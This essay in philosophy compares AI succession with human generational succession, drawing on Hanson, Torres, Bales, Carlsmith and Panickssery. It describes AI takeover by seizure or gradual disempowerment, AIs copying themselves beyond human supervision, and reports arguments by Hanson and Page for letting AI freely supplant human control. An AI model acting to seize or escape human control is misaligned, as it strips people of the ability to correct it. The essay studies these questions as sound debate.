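# Would Losing Control of the World to AI Be Morally Different from Losing It to Human Descendants?

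## What would it mean for humanity to lose control to a successor?

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how bad it would be if artificial intelligence came to run the world in place of human beings. Many rank it among the worst things that could happen. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, reply that every generation loses the world to the next, that AI systems are also our descendants, and that our human descendants would in time become strange to us anyway. The dispute draws on AI safety, political philosophy and the ethics of human extinction, and it is about how possible successors compare. A successor is whoever holds the main power over the world after present-day humans. Human descendants are future people linked to us by biological reproduction, including people changed by genetic or other technology. An artificial successor is an AI system or a population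 of them.

People who died in 1500 have no control over today's laws or religious habits, many of which would have appalled them, and few people think this wrongs them. So it is hard to see how losing control could be a catastrophe in itself. Either losing control to machines is worse for some further reason, or people worry too much about AI, or they have worried too little about losing control to their descendants.

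The idea that being replaced by machine heirs might be no loss goes back at least to *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) quotes Moravec's forecast of a "postbiological world" in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Torres finds this appalling, but Moravec was cheerful about it and suggested ways to help it along. His words "usurped" and "progeny" imply the two sides of the later argument, which is about whether such machines would be taking what isn't theirs or inheriting it.

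The disagreement became famous through an argument at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. According to a Business Insider account quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Torres attributes to Page the fuller position that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. In the reported exchange, neither man said how digital life forms would come to power or what would happen to the people they displaced.

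### What control is, and who has it

Writers on AI often warn of losing control without explaining what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to choose attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and then reliably achieve them. A goal here is a desired state of the world, or a range of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player does not control the result, because luck is not reliable.

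On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

- the ability to set goals, and to re-set them later;
- a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and going round again until the goal is reached;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way (they use the cybernetic term "requisite variety");
- sufficient agreement between the aims of the parts and the aims of the whole.

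The first two both involve the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose an AI government gave people everything they now want but left them no way to change course if they later wanted something else. By this standard, those people would have lost control, however content they were.

Most earlier definitions of "AI loss of control" concern human oversight failing to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people still control the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that they become less able to establish the truth.

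Conversely, an AI could become immensely capable without making humans less so. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains this by distinguishing power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the second is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and also leaves everyone else more capable. In practice, though, an AI might gain power-to by taking resources that humans need.

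Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. Chin and colleagues consider individuals, coordinated groups such as governments, and humanity as a whole, and they allow for holders with unclear boundaries and nobody in charge. Research communities spread over several continents, for example, pursue shared goals without a central office to approve them. A generation is not one of their three scales, but we need it for the puzzle about 1500. The people of 1500 have lost control completely, both as individuals and as a generation, because the dead set no goals. Their species has not lost control, because living humans still set goals, notice errors and undo some of what earlier centuries got wrong. They eradicated smallpox, for example, which nobody in 1500 could have set as a plausible goal.

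Whether a transfer of power counts as a loss of control depends on which group is said to have held it. If the group is the human species, control stays within it when descendants take over and leaves it when AI takes over. If the group is a dynasty, the Tudors lost control of England to the Stuarts in 1603. If the group is every intelligent being that human culture has produced, it includes AI, and control would stay within it under an AI government. The concept of control doesn't determine which group's loss matters morally.

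Chin and colleagues mention sceptics who think humanity never had any control to lose, but answer that control comes in degrees and at different levels, so losing it over minor matters need not mean losing it over important ones. That seems right, and it also shows how unevenly people hold control. A peasant in 1500 controlled a household and some fields. Most people alive now have hardly more say over the direction of civilisation than that peasant had, and the control they personally stand to lose is mostly over their own households.

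Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. Not all power over others is illegitimate, so a basketball coach who drills a consenting team for its own good does not dominate it. *Incapacitation* means losing the power to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The people of 1500 suffered only something like disenfranchisement at our hands, and only as a generation. A takeover by AI could involve all three losses, which makes it different from growing old and dying. But a gentle artificial successor might disenfranchise humanity while leaving daily life better than before.

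Bales defines disenfranchisement as a loss to the species. Rule by one human dictator does not count, because a human still plays the central part. So if a dozen people seized the world, humanity would remain enfranchised even though about eight billion people had no voice. That result is odd unless what matters is that some human has a say, rather than that people generally do. Bales does not claim that every form of disempowerment is bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

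Here, loss of control means that present humans, or humans in general, can no longer decide or correct how the world develops. In every century, the people then alive lose control to their descendants through ordinary succession. If the successor were artificial, humans in general would lose control too.

### Succession, replacement and extinction

Losing control is compatible with staying alive. An AI might govern a world full of comfortable humans, or posthumans might keep the old species around, as Torres puts it, the way people now keep dogs. *Replacement* is the stronger case in which humans also cease to exist. Bales keeps the two apart while noting that each makes the other likelier. A civilisation whose rulers do not care about humans has lost one protection against human extinction, and extinct humans do not usually influence anything. (Usually: they might leave behind a plan for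 AI systems to carry out.)

Replacement in turn covers very different outcomes. Torres distinguishes at least six types of human extinction, three of which bear on successors:

- *Terminal extinction*: Homo sapiens disappears forever.
- *Final extinction*: Homo sapiens disappears forever and leaves no successor.
- *Normative extinction*: there are successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

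An extinction is terminal but not final if the last unmodified humans die out while genetically engineered posthumans flourish, or if an AI kills everyone and carries on. If that AI then does nothing but make paperclips, a stock example in the field, the extinction is also normative. Whether someone considers an extinction normative depends on what they think successors ought to have, so two people can agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether the extinction is normative.

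The typology describes outcomes but not how they come about. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Derek Parfit illustrates the difference with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit disagreed, because only the second war prevents all future people from existing, along with whatever value their lives would have had. People who reject his view hold that only the dying is bad, since nobody is left to suffer from Being Extinct. Parfit's reasoning is less forceful if humanity has a successor. If future value is what matters, and an artificial successor would create it, then Being Extinct may be a small loss, and the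 objection to replacement has to rest on the deaths or on something peculiar to human beings.

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe mostly treat such heirs as part of humanity. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates why with a case in which natural selection, over millions of years, turns us into a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Homo sapiens is gone, but it would be strange to call that a disaster. A definition that equates catastrophe with the end of the species would wrongly count it as one.

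The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord speaks of humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he says the term should also include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns cites both passages in *'Humanity'* and shows that, on these definitions, humanity would still exist if uploaded minds or conscious AI systems carried on science, culture and flourishing after the last human had died.

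The two definitions classify the paperclip-maker differently. It is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on Bostrom's wording it belongs to humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, concludes that an AI could therefore kill every one of us without causing "human extinction". Bostrom would still count the paperclip-maker's takeover as an existential catastrophe, because his concept also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for *desirable* development. On Ord's definition, a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is not part of humanity. Both definitions thus support the intuitive verdict that the takeover would be a catastrophe, but both also leave room for a good artificial successor, so someone can work to prevent existential catastrophe in either sense without taking Musk's side against Page.

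Torres goes further and accuses people who hold such views of not caring whether Homo sapiens survives. That doesn't follow from the definitions alone. In the passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom discusses a species that evolves or modifies itself, and his approval depends on what it turns into. One can count an AI as an heir and still regard the killing of eight billion people as a monstrous crime, as Torres acknowledges elsewhere. Torres is persuasive on the practical point that two people who both say human extinction must be avoided may want opposite things.

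Finneron-Burns proposes defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, a world of brilliant machines without humans is no better than human extinction that leaves no successor. Humanity, in her sense, would also end if people came to depend on technology so heavily that they lost their intelligence, even though the species would survive. Why human bodies should be necessary is a question about partiality, the giving of extra weight to one's own family, group or species.

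### Six scenarios and a method for comparing them

Six scenarios keep these possibilities apart.

| Scenario | Who holds power afterwards | How power passes | Do humans still steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary descendants | People much like us | Birth, ageing and death | Yes |
| 2. Altered descendants | Genetically changed people, or uploads | Much as in 1, perhaps faster | Depends on who counts as human |
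| 3. AI by handover | AI systems | Humans knowingly agree to it | No |
| 4. AI by gradual disempowerment | AI systems | Many small delegations, with no seizure and no single decision | No |
| 5. AI by takeover | AI systems | Seizure against the will of those in power | No |
| 6. Human group by takeover | A few people, perhaps with AI as their instrument | Seizure, as in 5 | A few do |

In scenario 2, an upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. If the transfer works, the mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness survive.

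The table specifies who the successor is and how it gains control, but not what the successor is like (whether it is conscious, what it values) or what happens to the people then alive. These have to be specified for each case, and arguments about AI succession often go wrong by letting them vary unnoticed. Two stories in Alexander's blog post show how easily this happens. In the optimistic one, robots with recognisable hopes and dreams set off for the galaxy, make art, and remember their human forebears fondly, while humans stay on Earth or dwindle without anyone forcing them. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip-maker kills everybody. Nearly everyone prefers the first story, but we can learn very little from that preference because the stories differ in consciousness, culture, violence and the fate of living people all at once.

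We can avoid this problem by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. Torres, for example, describes two worlds in which people make music, do science and go to bars in exactly the same way, but in the second world nobody has any experiences. Anyone who thinks the second world is worthless must think so because it lacks consciousness, since the worlds are otherwise the same.

Alexander's other test case is harder to interpret. An alien fleet, more advanced than us and presumably conscious, is coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and concludes that basic rights to life, liberty and property explain why. He may well be right, but the aliens are also strangers who owe us nothing and have no ancestral tie to us, so the case combines violence with foreignness. To separate the two, we could imagine that the killers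 were our own great-grandchildren. If the verdict stays the same, Alexander is right that the use of force explains it.

Several pairs from the table serve the same purpose. Scenarios 5 and 6 both involve seizure, so if the rulers would be equally good or bad and would treat everyone else alike, any difference in our verdict must come from one set of rulers being human. Scenarios 3 and 5 can involve the same AI and differ only in consent. Scenario 4 is the nearest artificial counterpart to scenario 1, since in both of them power shifts slowly without anyone deciding that it should. The match is imperfect because parents lose influence to their children over decades and then die, whereas people in scenario 4 might lose theirs with half their lives ahead of them and would have to live under the result.

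The method has limits. The importance of one factor may depend on another. Consent might matter a lot when the successor is good and little when it is dreadful, and then no single pair of cases will show its importance. Readers also tend to ignore stipulations. Many who are told that an AI is kind and conscious still picture a paperclip maximizer, so they judge a different case from the one described.

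Ancestry is the hardest difference to isolate. We would have to suppose that the uploads and AI systems in scenarios 2 and 3 have indistinguishable minds and both receive power by agreement, then ask whether descent from particular humans makes the uploads better heirs. Hanson would object to this comparison because he thinks the AI systems are also descendants.

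## Are AI systems descendants of humanity?

Hanson means the word literally. In 2023, in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he called future human-level AI systems "literally our descendants" and said that to fight them for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. He restated the argument in his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, and defended its key word in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Put together, the three pieces give this argument:

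1. Selection acts on anything that tends to cause later things like itself, whatever it is made of. Those later things are its descendants.
2. Human evolution now runs mostly through culture rather than DNA.
3. AI systems inherit human culture, so they are our descendants.
4. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones.
5. Human-level AI systems do not exist yet, so they are not rivals who live alongside us. They are descendants, and we should indulge them.

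Hanson thinks people have long expected their descendants to hold different values, become more powerful and win conflicts with them, and he wants people to tolerate the same from AI. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he adds that AI should be free to develop its own culture, as each human generation is when it grows up.

### How little it takes to be a descendant

In Hanson's general version of Darwin's theory, a thing can cause similar future things by lasting (its future self counts as one), by making its neighbours more like itself, or by producing new things. So a person who picks up another's habits is that person's cultural descendant, although nobody's DNA has changed.

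This lets in almost anything a person influences, and Hanson accepts that. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, those are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them. He compares them to infertile mules. An avalanche goes on for longer, as does a nuclear explosion, but both end. A computer virus will probably die out soon too, unless it can vary its copies, in which case it might found a longer lineage. A novel resembles its author and may lead other people to write similar novels, and then those writers and their books are all the author's descendants. (Novels do depend on humans for their reproduction far more than humans depend on novels.)

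Since it is so easy to be a descendant, Hanson needs some way to say which ones deserve indulgence. He picks out those who:

- inherit more features from you;
- most need your support;
- do least harm to your other descendants;
- seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different circumstances.

Hanson expects advanced AI to do unusually well by these criteria, but most of his support for this concerns inheritance. Two of the criteria, needing support and being able to spread almost anywhere, also conflict, because a population that can spread that widely won't need help for long. And an AI that killed future humans or pushed them aside, as people fear, would do badly on the criterion about harm, because those humans are our descendants too.

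He thinks that unlikely. He argued in Quillette that developers watch and test AI agents closely, and that AI was still at least decades from being able to replace humans on most job tasks. The forecast about jobs looks much less plausible now. These are predictions about how AI will behave, and AI's descent from humanity is no evidence for them.

### Two kinds of inheritance

There is decent evidence that culture now changes people faster than genes do. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the two using a standard formula for how quickly a trait changes under selection:

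ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the rate of change in the trait, h² is its heritability (the share of variation that comes from inherited differences), S is how far selection shifts the trait in one generation, and G is the length of a generation. Waring and Wood think culture can have the advantage in h², S and G, but G is the clearest case. Genetic generations take a decade or two, while a person can learn something and pass it on within seconds. If h² and S are equal, a practice that people pass on once a year changes twenty times as fast as a gene with a twenty-year generation. The University of Maine's account of their work, *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, gives the example of eyeglasses, which correct faults in vision that natural selection would once have acted on.

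Besides speed, Hanson's argument needs his claim that most of what codes for human behaviour now sits in culture. Waring and Wood propose an index for something close to this. It takes the differences between people that culture and genes together explain, and measures the share that culture explains. But they admit that the effects of culture and genes are hard to separate even for a single trait such as cooperativeness. Their earlier review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021), reports a rival view that genes constrain culture.

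An index of differences also leaves out whatever everybody shares. If all humans can grieve, the capacity for grief explains none of the differences between them, however much it matters. Waring and Wood themselves think it likely that humans evolved a genetic capacity for cooperation and that culture determines its forms. An AI that learns from human writing learns those forms, but the speed of cultural evolution doesn't show whether it also gets the capacity.

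This gap matters because people learn culture by watching what others do and reconstructing it for themselves, as Waring and Wood explain. Learners don't copy the contents of their teachers' brains. A human child has the same kind of brain as its teachers, so a child who learns to say "sorry for your loss" will probably come to mean it. An AI might produce the same words by quite different means. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that AI brains don't work like ours, which makes AI a very inferior way of spreading creatures like ourselves. Hanson defines "genes" as whatever codes for behaviour, which doesn't account for this difference.

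*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post, objects instead that Hanson confuses genes with memes, or units of culture. It argues that each human body carries many independent lines of inheritance, and that AI systems will inherit from our memes but not from our DNA. On this view, people who protest against AI are defending one lineage against competition from another, which is not a mistake in evolutionary terms. The post adds that Hanson's scheme would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants. Researchers in the field do distinguish genes from culture; *Not by Selection Alone*, a recent survey, describes them as separate but deeply intertwined inheritance systems.

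Hanson says openly that he is using "genes" in a broad sense, so it is a little unfair to call this a muddle. But the objection seriously weakens the argument he builds on that usage. Most parents pass on their DNA and their language to the same children, so they seldom have to choose between the two lineages. AI systems can inherit our language but not our DNA, and evolutionary theory doesn't tell anyone which lineage to favor. Someone who hopes for grandchildren and someone who hopes that mathematics will continue after her death can both say that they care about descendants, but they may want opposite things from AI policy.

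Hanson also overstates how settled his technical term is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Richard Dawkins held that natural selection requires replicators, things that copy themselves, while other accounts require only reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hanson that selection can work in any material. It requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. But they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is a marginal case. In the central cases, offspring inherit traits from a few parents, with small, blind changes. AI developers mix lineages by borrowing from one another, redesign systems in large leaps, and choose with some foresight which ones to keep.

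Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction, and an AI that helps write its successor's code still doesn't decide whether anybody will train or release that successor. People have bred dogs for thousands of years without regarding them as human descendants. Hanson reasonably replies that dogs descend from wolves, whereas a language model has no ancestry outside human culture. So the claim of cultural descent has some merit, even if the descent is messy and leaves out much of what human children inherit.

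### What evolution "approves" of

Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over future ones, presumably meaning that creatures with this preference left fewer descendants. That may well be true, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to act. By Hanson's own account, humans also evolved to suspect and fight rivals, and to do so more fiercely the more the rivals differ from them. If evolved tendencies were reasons, this one would be a reason to hate foreigners. Anyone who rejects that conclusion should also deny that our evolved tendency to indulge our descendants is a reason to indulge them. Wood makes a similar point to the University of Maine, saying that evolution can create "both good solutions and brutal outcomes".

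Hanson may only be explaining an error, in which a strange and powerful newcomer sets off our instinct for dealing with rivals, and the instinct misfires because no rival is there yet. That would be a good point against someone whose fear of AI is only instinctive, but not against someone who thinks AI might kill people and can explain why. And if the rivalry instinct misfires here, so does the nurturing one. Another reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argued that our instincts and traditions have taught us to care about biological descendants but not about AI, and that using the same word for both doesn't extend that concern to AI.

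The argument is strongest as an appeal to consistency in our attitudes toward great-grandchildren and AI, and in that form it doesn't need instinct. But it works only if AI resembles great-grandchildren in whatever makes it reasonable to accept them as successors.

In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Rob Bensinger republished an early piece in which Hanson argues that faster change causes conflict between generations whether the heirs are machines or people. Bensinger says in a short reply that you can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but it wouldn't follow that we should treat it as we treat our children. He argues that somebody has to show that AI is like a descendant "on the dimensions that matter".

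Hanson has in a way already granted these examples, since his definition includes viruses and explosions, and he could answer that they do badly by his criteria. But those criteria rank a computer virus that can alter its copies above one that can't, because its lineage may last longer, even though it is worse for everyone who owns a computer. The ability to spread is only welcome in a descendant if what it spreads is good. Much the same is true of inheriting our features, since those include cruelty.

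Bensinger also points out that we may be able to choose how closely an AI resembles a descendant. If developers could build either a sentient or a non-sentient system, someone who favours the sentient one because AIs are our descendants has the reasoning backwards. The system would resemble a descendant that closely only if developers chose to make it sentient.

### Rivals as well as descendants

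Our great-grandchildren mostly arrive around the time we die, but AI systems may arrive sooner. Hanson responds by comparing Earth and space. All humans now live on Earth, but some may one day live in space, and people on Earth might then reasonably see them as rivals. He says it would make little sense for us to act now to prevent or enslave the people in space, because both groups are our descendants. He sees AI systems the same way, as descendants who will expand into the space of possible minds.

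In the collection by Brin and colleagues, Hanson says that artificial general intelligences are *now* descendants and not rivals because they do not yet exist. That classification could only be temporary, because once such an AI exists and competes with us for resources, it fits his description of a rival. By August 2026, in *Tool Vs. Companion Digital Minds*, he was writing about the digital minds that humanity is rapidly creating, some of which people treat as tools and others as companions, though these need not be the general intelligences he had in mind in 2024.

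In any case, it is odd to judge a rival by when it comes into existence. If we can foresee that we are building a rival, the best time to act is before it exists. Suppose people learned that the first space colony was certain to bombard the Earth. They would have excellent reason to stop the launch, for their own sake and for that of their other descendants, even though the colonists would be descendants too. Hanson could correctly reply that nobody knows anything so definite about AI, but then the disagreement is about how likely the harm is.

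He also allows an exception in Quillette, saying that some hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Those people might be a minority, since any family can produce emigrants. Applied to AI, the exception covers nearly everyone who cares about genetic descendants because, uploads aside, no one's genetic descendants will be AI systems.

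A descendant can also be a rival. By Hanson's definition, a firm that copies a competitor's product becomes that competitor's descendant, even while trying to bankrupt it. The same thing happens in families. The Mughal emperor Shah Jahan had good reason to fear his son Aurangzeb, who took the throne in 1658 and imprisoned his father in the fort at Agra, where Shah Jahan died eight years later.

Hanson expects a very unequal contest. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he predicts that many digital minds would run much faster than human ones, and that their cultures would quickly evolve away from ours and soon dominate the world. He finds it inexplicable that some people expect extermination to follow. But if AI cultures move away from ours that fast, later AI systems will have inherited less and less from us, which weakens their claim to indulgence by his first criterion. Hanson would answer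 that human values will change a great deal too. Boudry and Friederich are more worried about such competition. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could start to favour selfish ones, which would be dangerous to human societies whatever culture they started with.

### The chimps and the llamas

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery says she could accept a succession that happens through very gradual improvement, in which each generation endorses the next and no particular moment counts as a replacement. Her example is chimps evolving into humans. (Strictly, humans and chimps share an ancestor, but this doesn't affect her point.) She couldn't accept one in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and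 take over the planet.

Panickssery's main objection to the llamas rests on a preference for her own kind, but the story is useful even to people who don't share that preference. The llamas exist because chimps farmed them, and they might have picked up many chimp habits, so Hanson would have to count them as descendants of a sort, whereas most people would say that livestock had replaced the chimps.

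However, the story can't show that ancestry is what matters, because the llamas also sterilise everybody, and doing it peacefully is not much better. It would seem about as bad if the chimps' own brilliant grandchildren sterilised the ordinary chimps. The outcome would seem much better if the llamas left the chimps' fertility alone, and the chimps got to know them and asked them to run things. Some people would still feel uneasy about that, and only this remaining unease could be about ancestry.

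Her own variations suggest that she cares about more than biology. Suppose someone uploaded her and her family to a computer and simulated their evolution at enormous speed. She thinks it might be fine for the resulting people to leave the simulation and repopulate the world, as long as it had no bugs and everyone along the way lived an equally real life, because she values her children apart from any grandchildren they produce. She might even agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her remote descendant, if she could reflect on and endorse each step. In both cases she wants an unbroken series of people in which everyone counts for their own sake.

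Ordinary human descent only loosely meets Panickssery's condition about endorsement. Many parents disapprove of their children, and the people of 1500 had no chance to endorse us. An AI could conceivably join such a line of descent if people gave it power in stages and were content at every stage. But Panickssery doubts that developers will build AI through anything like her gradual process, and she seems right.

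### Which relations could matter

One being can be another's descendant because it carries the other's genes or learned the other's culture, or because the other created it or chose it as an heir. In most families all four relations go together, so the single word "descendant" is usually enough. AI systems do not carry our genes, but we created them, they have learned part of our culture, and we could choose them as heirs.

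The fact that humans create AI systems matters morally, but it isn't specifically a reason to indulge them. People who make something are responsible for what it does to others and, if it can suffer, for what happens to it. This responsibility is a reason to treat a sentient AI decently and an equally good reason not to build a dangerous one.

Cultural inheritance matters to the extent that the things passed on are worth having. Someone who loves music and science has a reason to be glad if AI systems carry them on after us, and perhaps a stronger reason if the systems can enjoy them, but no reason to be glad if they inherit our ability to commit fraud. A successor with no link to us might therefore be nearly as welcome if it cared about music and science in the same way.

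Adoption poses a problem for the view that descendants must share our genes. Adoptive parents owe their children as much as other parents do, so strong obligations don't require shared DNA. It could still be reasonable to prefer genetic descendants when choosing who should inherit the world, but only if partiality towards one's own kind is defensible, which the theory of selection can't establish.

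Choosing an heir is the relation most like adoption, and it can create real obligations, because people who take someone on have made a commitment. They can also get to know a candidate before choosing. One reader of Panickssery's essay would want to meet any successor first and find that it brought the same joy as watching a young human play and learn. It is much less clear who could choose an heir for humanity. A company that releases a model has not adopted it on humanity's behalf, and an AI that seized power would not have been anyone's choice. Aurangzeb was not his father's choice either, since Shah Jahan had wanted the throne to go to Aurangzeb's elder brother, Dara Shikoh. But the AI would be in a weaker position than Aurangzeb, who was at least Shah Jahan's son.

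## Would human descendants keep our values better than AI would?

People who fear an AI government more than a government of their great-grandchildren expect AI to have different values from ours, and few would give ancestry as the reason for their fear. Hanson's oldest argument on the subject is that our great-grandchildren's values will also differ from ours.

### Three trends and a substitution

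He made the argument in the 2012 comment that Bensinger republished, which replies to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly make itself more capable. Hanson begins with three historical trends:

1. Humanity's total power and capacity have consistently grown.
2. The growth has become faster, mostly in jumps, as primates gave way to human foragers, then farmers, then industry.
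3. Values have changed as well, and they changed faster when capacity did.

In a companion article, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he gives figures for the second trend. The forager population doubled about every hundred thousand years, and the farming population about every thousand years. Over the past century, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years. After another jump of similar size in the growth rate, the economy might double every few months.

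Change has sped up but human lives have not become shorter, so each person now lives through more of it. Older people share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and whose values they dislike, and Hanson expects this to get worse as change speeds up further. Muehlhauser and Salamon fear machines that outclass humans at everything and might destroy whatever humans value. Hanson replaces the machines in their passage with "descendants", and it still makes sense. He concludes that it hardly matters whether our successors are machines or biological, because people's fear of AI is a fear of powerful descendants with different values.

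The substitution works because the worries about AI and about human descendants have the same form, but they may differ greatly in size. One reader of the republished comment objected that human generations disagree about which god to worship or which enemies they may kill, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Another pointed out that people have seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate their ancestors.

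Hanson accepts that AI could change the conflict, though not always for the worse. He says in the companion article that copying minds directly, instead of growing new ones from infancy, might keep a new generation's values closer to those of the previous one. Writing values explicitly into a design might also make them easier to pass on. So the comparison between human and artificial successors depends on how far each starts from our values and how fast each moves away from them.

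### Does the case against AI prove too much?

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson posted a reply, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In his paraphrase, the book argues that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new conditions. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like sucralose, or sex with contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us. Joyful or otherwise valuable minds are also rare among possible minds, so the AI systems that replaced us would probably not have them.

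Hanson objects that the argument doesn't depend on the successor being an AI. Any future population that selection or training has changed would also have unpredictable wants. If it were much more powerful than the people who hadn't changed, the argument implies that it would kill them too and that neither group would be happy.

Hanson considers two reasons the argument might apply only to AI. The first is that AI may change faster. He replies that human culture also changes fast, and he doesn't see why calendar time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved live through. The second is that AI systems are more pliable than people, but he thinks culture makes people very pliable too. He also doubts the argument's premises. It seems to him that joy is likely to be common and that an AI's training is some evidence of what it will later want. People may also have a long period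 in which to watch how AI behaves and reward or discourage that behavior.

If those doubts are right, the book's argument fails regardless of the comparison with human descendants. The comparison is a problem only for someone who accepts the argument about AI but rejects it about people, and that person needs to point to a difference between the two. A comment under Hanson's post offers one, using the analogy of a car engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but engineers who understand a working design can change it and keep it working, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. On this view, value survives when creatures who care about it deliberately make others who care about it.

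That is a good answer for engines. But if Hanson is right about history, most changes in human values have been more like random changes to the blueprint than like engineering, yet people still fall in love and tell jokes. Either values have drifted more slowly than he thinks, or something in human beings limits the drift.

The claim about unpredictability is also less one-sided than it looks. When Grilo (2026) reposted *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a commenter, Falk Lieder, argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable after all. Any creature with limited attention will use crude signs to recognise food, and sooner or later something will imitate the signs. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't work for peacocks' tails, or for poetry, chess and monasticism. Grunewald seems right, but his examples are awkward for the pessimists too. Selection produced poetry without anybody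 being able to foresee it, and most of us are glad that it did. (We would be, of course, since the same process produced us.)

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he regards the extra fear as prejudice in favour of one's own group. He expects AI systems to be more like us, and future humans less like us, than the pessimists do.

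Hanson supports the first part by arguing that developers will design AI systems to fill roles that humans have filled, and that law and social pressure will restrain AI as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. A system can do an accountant's job without having an accountant's values. And the law protects people from one another partly because no group can simply ignore it, but AI systems might be able to if they held most of the hard power.

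Carlsmith takes the second part more seriously. Human values have changed a great deal through competition, accident and new technology, and they would keep changing without AI. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much, but he asks what would follow if Hanson were right. If human values drifted until our descendants made a world as worthless to us as one made by a paperclip-making AI, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to worry about human descendants too, but no reason to worry less about AI.

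Hanson can reply that he doesn't regard the strange future as worthless. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three of Hanson's conversations with critics, so the wording below is Lantz's. In these conversations, Hanson fears above all that humanity will become so wary of change that it stays in the solar system and slowly decays. He would rather have weird descendants who fill a million galaxies. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks what would disappoint him, he says vast uniformity without complexity. So Hanson also has values that a successor could fail to keep. But he wants much less from a successor than most people do, so people who want more can't rely on his reasons for being calm.

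### Would Aristotle approve of us?

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test because nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they hadn't made us more like them.

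Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature. On one traditional view, he would come to agree that nobody is if we explained why. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and the change in values since his time would be no loss to him, even though it would have shocked him at first.

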